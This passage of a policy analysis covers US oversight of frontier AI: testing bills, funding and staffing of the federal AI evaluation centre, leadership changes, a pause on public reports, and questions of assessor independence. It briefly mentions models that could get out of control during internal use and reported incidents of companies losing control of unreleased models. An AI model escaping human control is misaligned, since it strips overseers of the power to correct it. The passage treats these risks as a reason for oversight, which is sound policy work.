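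The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally. This would close a gap in the executive order, whose 30-day window depends on a planned release. A company can use a new model for months to write code or do research without releasing it, and the model could do damage if it got out of control during that time.

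The SAFE draft would also let the centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027.

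None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that lapse in January would have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control. Of the three December proposals, only SAFE has a Republican backer, and it is still a draft.

### Private verifiers or government testers?

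FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, while SAFE relies on government staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with technology that moves faster than any law. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, a lenient verifier may win more business than a strict one, unless the government takes licences away from verifiers whose clients later cause harm.

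The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs. With so few, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This seems right for now. Private assessors would make more sense if the rules later covered hundreds of companies, or for routine checks such as whether a company follows its own security plan. Tests that need classified information would still have to involve the government.

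### Is compulsory testing worth the delay?

The strongest practical argument for voluntary testing is speed. In July the centre put the best Chinese model it had fully assessed about four months behind the American frontier in cyber skills. A government test that delayed every American release by 30 days could use up a quarter of that lead, and the 90 days in the May draft could use up three quarters. RANE warned that restrictions on releases could let Chinese rivals win the competition for foreign sales.

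Those fractions are upper limits, because developers spend weeks on their own tests before a launch and the government can test at the same time. A delayed release also doesn't have to slow research, because the company can keep building its next model. Testing would hold companies back much more if the government had no deadline, or if each small update needed a new test.

The need for flexibility is a better argument against writing a particular test into law than against making testing compulsory. A statute that named one benchmark could be out of date before it took effect. Congress could avoid this by requiring developers to submit to testing and letting the testers choose the tests, though companies would then be less certain what they had to pass.

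A law can force a company to hand over a model, but candour is harder to preserve. The centre's work with OpenAI and Anthropic also depended on inside information that the companies chose to share. A company that resented the test could supply only the model with its safeguards on, so compulsory access would have to include a version with them off. Even then, the testers might learn less from an unwilling company than they do now from a willing one.

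One argument for compulsory testing is that careful developers are the most likely to volunteer, so testers may learn least about the models that most need testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised a letter to Senate leaders, signed by Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media among others, asking for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. The signers argue that companies disclose only what they choose to when transparency is voluntary, and that they haven't been open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

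Competition makes this worse, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Companies sometimes stop anyway, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the September accord. A rule for everyone would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping, at least among American companies, but it couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights.

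The present arrangement does worst on equal treatment. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that compulsory vetting would let an administration demand concessions, including limits on speech, in exchange for approval. That danger is real, but the events of June suggest that officials already have such leverage without a vetting law. A statute could reduce that leverage by requiring published criteria, setting deadlines and letting companies go to court, but one that let officials refuse a model on vague national security grounds would make it permanent.

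Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the executive order already has the basic structure of a workable system and only failed to make it mandatory. If Congress built on the order, the most important detail might be what happens when the government misses its deadline. The order lets the developer go ahead, whereas a strict licensing rule would keep the model off the market, so a shortage of testers would hold up everyone.

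One compromise would be to adapt the rule for drug trials. A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people must apply to the FDA, and can begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. Under a similar rule for AI, developers would have to submit covered models, and the government would have 30 days to stop one, with written reasons. The government would need enough skilled testers to find a serious problem in that time, because otherwise dangerous models would pass by default.

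## Does the centre have the money, staff and independence for the job?

The centre may not have enough testers for a 30-day rule. Its team is small, its leadership has changed twice since April 2026, and it is no longer clear who directs it.

### The budget and the staff

Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the centre in the 2026 fiscal year, so NIST could give it less and still comply. The same budget statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI work as a whole. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million.

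ABC News reports that the $10 million is about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer, which includes the loan in the centre's budget, reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money. The two comparisons roughly agree, since both imply a British budget of $80–90 million. Staff estimates differ more. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the centre's staff, whereas the trade group that endorsed S. 3952 in February said it had ten times as many.

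The White House wants the centre to grow. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes adding $16 million to a base of $11 million, with 34 new posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million rather than $27 million. AI is the only programme that would get an increase. NIST's overall budget would fall by more than half under the request, though two-thirds of the cut comes from ending one-off projects chosen by members of Congress. A House version would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14%.

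These cuts could hurt the centre too, because it depends on colleagues elsewhere in NIST. The request would cut $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy, and NIST's cybersecurity staff wrote the agency's guide to attacks on AI systems.

With the increase, NIST would aim to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 instead of five by 2029. That works out to $4 million per extra report in 2027, although the money would also pay for tests that stay confidential.

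Recruiting staff may be harder than getting the money. The best-paid new scientists would earn $169,279 a year, and frontier labs pay experienced researchers several times that. NIST's budget assumes the new posts will be empty a quarter of the time. H.R. 9363, the House bill on the centre, would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it, according to Roll Call. Some good people still accept government pay. For example, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, is the centre's head of AI safety.

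### What the Senate bill's functions might cost

The Senate bill doesn't specify how much money its seventeen functions would get, but we can roughly estimate their cost from NIST's request. The request includes about $470,000 a year for each of the 34 new posts, to cover pay, computing, equipment and contracts. The table applies that figure to plausible team sizes. The last row uses the invented laboratory charges from the discussion of the Department of Energy.

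| Work | Assumed size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models and publishing results | NIST's whole request | $27 million |
| Blue-teaming | 10 posts | $4.7 million |
| Security guidance, toolkits and data standards | 12 posts | $5.7 million |
| Checking the metrics that others use | 8 posts | $3.8 million |
| Helping other agencies and running the consortium | 6 posts | $2.8 million |
| Work with allies and standards bodies | 6 posts | $2.8 million |
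| The list of occupations and the study of chip supply | 2 posts | $0.9 million |
| Classified tests at the national laboratories | 5 specialists and one large test of four models | $3 million |

The total is about $51 million, but the team sizes are guesses, and some of the $27 million would already pay for guidance. Halving the 44 extra posts would cut the total to about $40 million, and doubling them would raise it to just over $70 million. Even the lowest figure is about twice the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363.

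Obernolte withdrew an amendment for $100 million, which would have covered all of them. Transformer attributes the bill's lower figure to a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding the authorisation ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for the centre.

The centre's workload is growing. According to NIST, the centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, evaluate AI models before the government buys them.

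### Three leaders since April

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, ran the centre for four days in April before the White House removed him. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November.

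It is unclear why Fall left. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised the matter with the Commerce Secretary in August. In a single letter, Khanna (2026) first called the departure a resignation and later, citing press reports, an ousting.

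The centre's technical work continued. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a few days before the news of Fall's resignation and its assessment of Kimi K3 a few days after. The acting head also runs all of NIST, so he probably has less time to argue for the centre's budget or its right to publish. He may also be reluctant to make long-term plans for a successor.

### Reporting to the White House

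Formally, the centre answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick through NIST. In April he reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. The official explanation, according to Reuters, citing The Information, was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

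In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. By then Trump had made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, and a task force under Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

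Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. ABC News reports that others think being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

The hopeful view has some support, because the centre had little influence when it was further from the White House. It seems to have tested Anthropic's withdrawn model days before the company switched it off in June. But according to Transformer, the decision came from a struggle among officials and business leaders whom the president listened to, and the tests seem to have mattered little. Senior staff working in the White House would have a better chance of being heard next time.

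Money is a weaker reason for the move, because the White House had asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget months before October. The critics can also point to the timing of earlier events. The two White House officials reportedly began helping to manage the centre in the same month that Burns lost his job, and an order to stop publishing followed in June. This doesn't prove that either man was responsible.

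There is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of the centre's findings, and in July it still published findings in GLM-5.2's favour. This is reassuring about the reports it publishes, but not about any that officials hold back. An informal reporting line makes a decision to hold back a report hard to trace, because there may be no written record of who made it.

### What stopped in June

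According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the instruction covered reports on the capabilities of leading models. In November the Associated Press reported more broadly that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

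That was too broad, as the centre's own publications show:

| Type of material | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | Three, from September 2025 to May 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and a later item on GLM-5.3 |
| Findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | In both 2025 assessments, but not in May 2026 | None in the July assessments |
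| Reports mainly about an American model | Joint tests with Britain in 2024 | None |
| Comparisons with American models | Scores for named models | Named for GLM-5.2; mainly an unnamed group in the text on Kimi K3 |
| Guidance | Drafts and research reports | Practices for handling incidents, and a draft on measuring uplift |

The pause in assessments of Chinese models had ended by 17 July, when the GLM-5.2 report came out. Officials may have stopped all assessments in June and then allowed reports on Chinese models, or they may approve each report separately. They have confirmed neither explanation.

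The clearest continuing gap is in reports about American models. It began long before June, as the centre had published none since the Biden administration. The instruction may have prevented new reports, but outsiders can't tell whether the centre had planned any.

The findings on propaganda also disappeared before June. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the centre to study these subjects and publish the results "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to decide whether to publish. Although the administration told the centre to pause reports of this kind, its budget request also includes $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, partly to promote AI that protects free speech.

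There is a good argument for withholding some results. A detailed report on which models build the best exploits could help criminals choose one, and might reveal something about the secret threshold for covered models. The argument is much weaker for results on mathematics or political bias, but a blanket pause covers those too.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued in a letter of 30 June that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, not to Lutnick, so he evidently thought the White House could lift the pause.

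In August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the leadership changes, the block on assessment reports and the removal of web pages about testing agreements with developers. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and how the department would handle the risks of Chinese open-weight models while the centre had no permanent director. He asked for answers by 1 September.

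### Writing the test and judging the result

Independence from politicians is one problem. Another arises when the same office writes a standard and decides who has met it. If the standard has a mistake, nobody else is in a position to notice. The office could also interpret an awkward result generously, or change the test after seeing who failed.

The executive order has this weakness, because the NSA both helps to set the threshold for covered models and applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes to put outside assessors between the developers and the agencies. They would come from federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit organisations that work mainly for one government sponsor. She names four candidates:

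- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

These centres already work on AI and cybersecurity, have secure buildings, and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners".

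She accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. She gives no total. If a review took ten specialists 30 days, and each cost $400,000 a year, labour would cost about $330,000 per model, which is small next to the cost of building a frontier model. The delay could matter more. Under the order, the government has at most 30 days with each model, so the outside assessors would have to work alongside the NSA instead of starting after it had finished.

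The proposed assessors would be independent of AI companies but less so of the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, so that centre would be checking the work of its main customer. The Software Engineering Institute could have a different conflict, because another team at Carnegie Mellon developed ExploitBench, one of the tests the federal AI centre uses. Choosing different assessors for different tests would avoid the most obvious conflicts.

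### How NIST divides the work for encryption

NIST has decades of experience with keeping these jobs partly separate. Its standard FIPS 140-3 sets security requirements for the hardware and software that encrypt government data. The manufacturer pays a private laboratory to test each product. NIST and Canada's cyber security centre then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. Another NIST programme, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, checks that the laboratories are competent. Agencies that encrypt sensitive information generally have to use certified products, so a company without a certificate can lose its government customers.

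This system lets a small government staff supervise far more tests than it could run itself, but it is slow. Manufacturers have at times waited more than a year for a certificate, by which time they may have a newer version of the product. A year's delay would make most assessments of AI models useless.

The encryption programme also shows that separate testers can't make up for a bad standard. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers pointed out the next year that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output and so break the encryption. NIST withdrew its support only in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. In the meantime, certified products included the generator, because the laboratories checked whether products followed the standard, not whether it was safe.

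Outside experts found that flaw because NIST had published the standard. They can't check the NSA's AI benchmark in the same way because it is classified. Assessors with security clearances could do some of that checking, provided their job included challenging the benchmark as well as applying it.

NIST does all the work on its face recognition tests but sets no pass mark, so each buyer decides what is good enough. The AI centre's present work is similar. The centre can safely both write guidelines and test models, and the testing probably improves the guidelines, because staff learn which methods fail in practice.

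The case for separation would be much stronger if the centre's results decided whether a company could sell a model. The draft Great American AI Act would have moved the centre out of NIST and put it in charge of the private auditors, according to Transformer. NIST could then have kept writing the methods while the centre supervised compliance. That seems better than leaving both jobs with one small team.

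### What a law could change

Either S. 3952 or H.R. 9363 would protect the centre from a Commerce Secretary who wanted to close it. That security might also help the centre recruit, since people may hesitate to leave a well-paid job for an office that could be closed.

A law that authorises $20 million a year doesn't provide the money, because Congress decides spending in separate bills each year. Those bills could replace "up to" with "no less than", so that NIST couldn't spend the centre's share on something else.

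Publication would be easier to fix. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within 60 days, leaving out working attacks and trade secrets. Officials who wanted to withhold a summary would have to tell the relevant committees why. Developers might refuse to share unreleased models if they expected every result to become public, so for those models the centre could publish only how many it had tested and whether developers had repaired the flaws. Under such a rule, the June pause would have been unlawful, or officials would at least have had to explain it.

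Protecting the director is harder. Congress could set a fixed term and require notice before a dismissal. It already requires 30 days' notice for inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without it. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

H.R. 9363 would also order a study of whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. But each of those departments has its own interests. Energy and War, for example, both want to use the most capable models.

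Influence depends on more than legal status. Britain's institute, like the American centre, has no direct regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The comparison may be unfair, since the centre reports to developers in confidence. Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to get the centre's assessment before restricting a model and to respond to it in writing, but it couldn't make the president's advisers take the assessment seriously.
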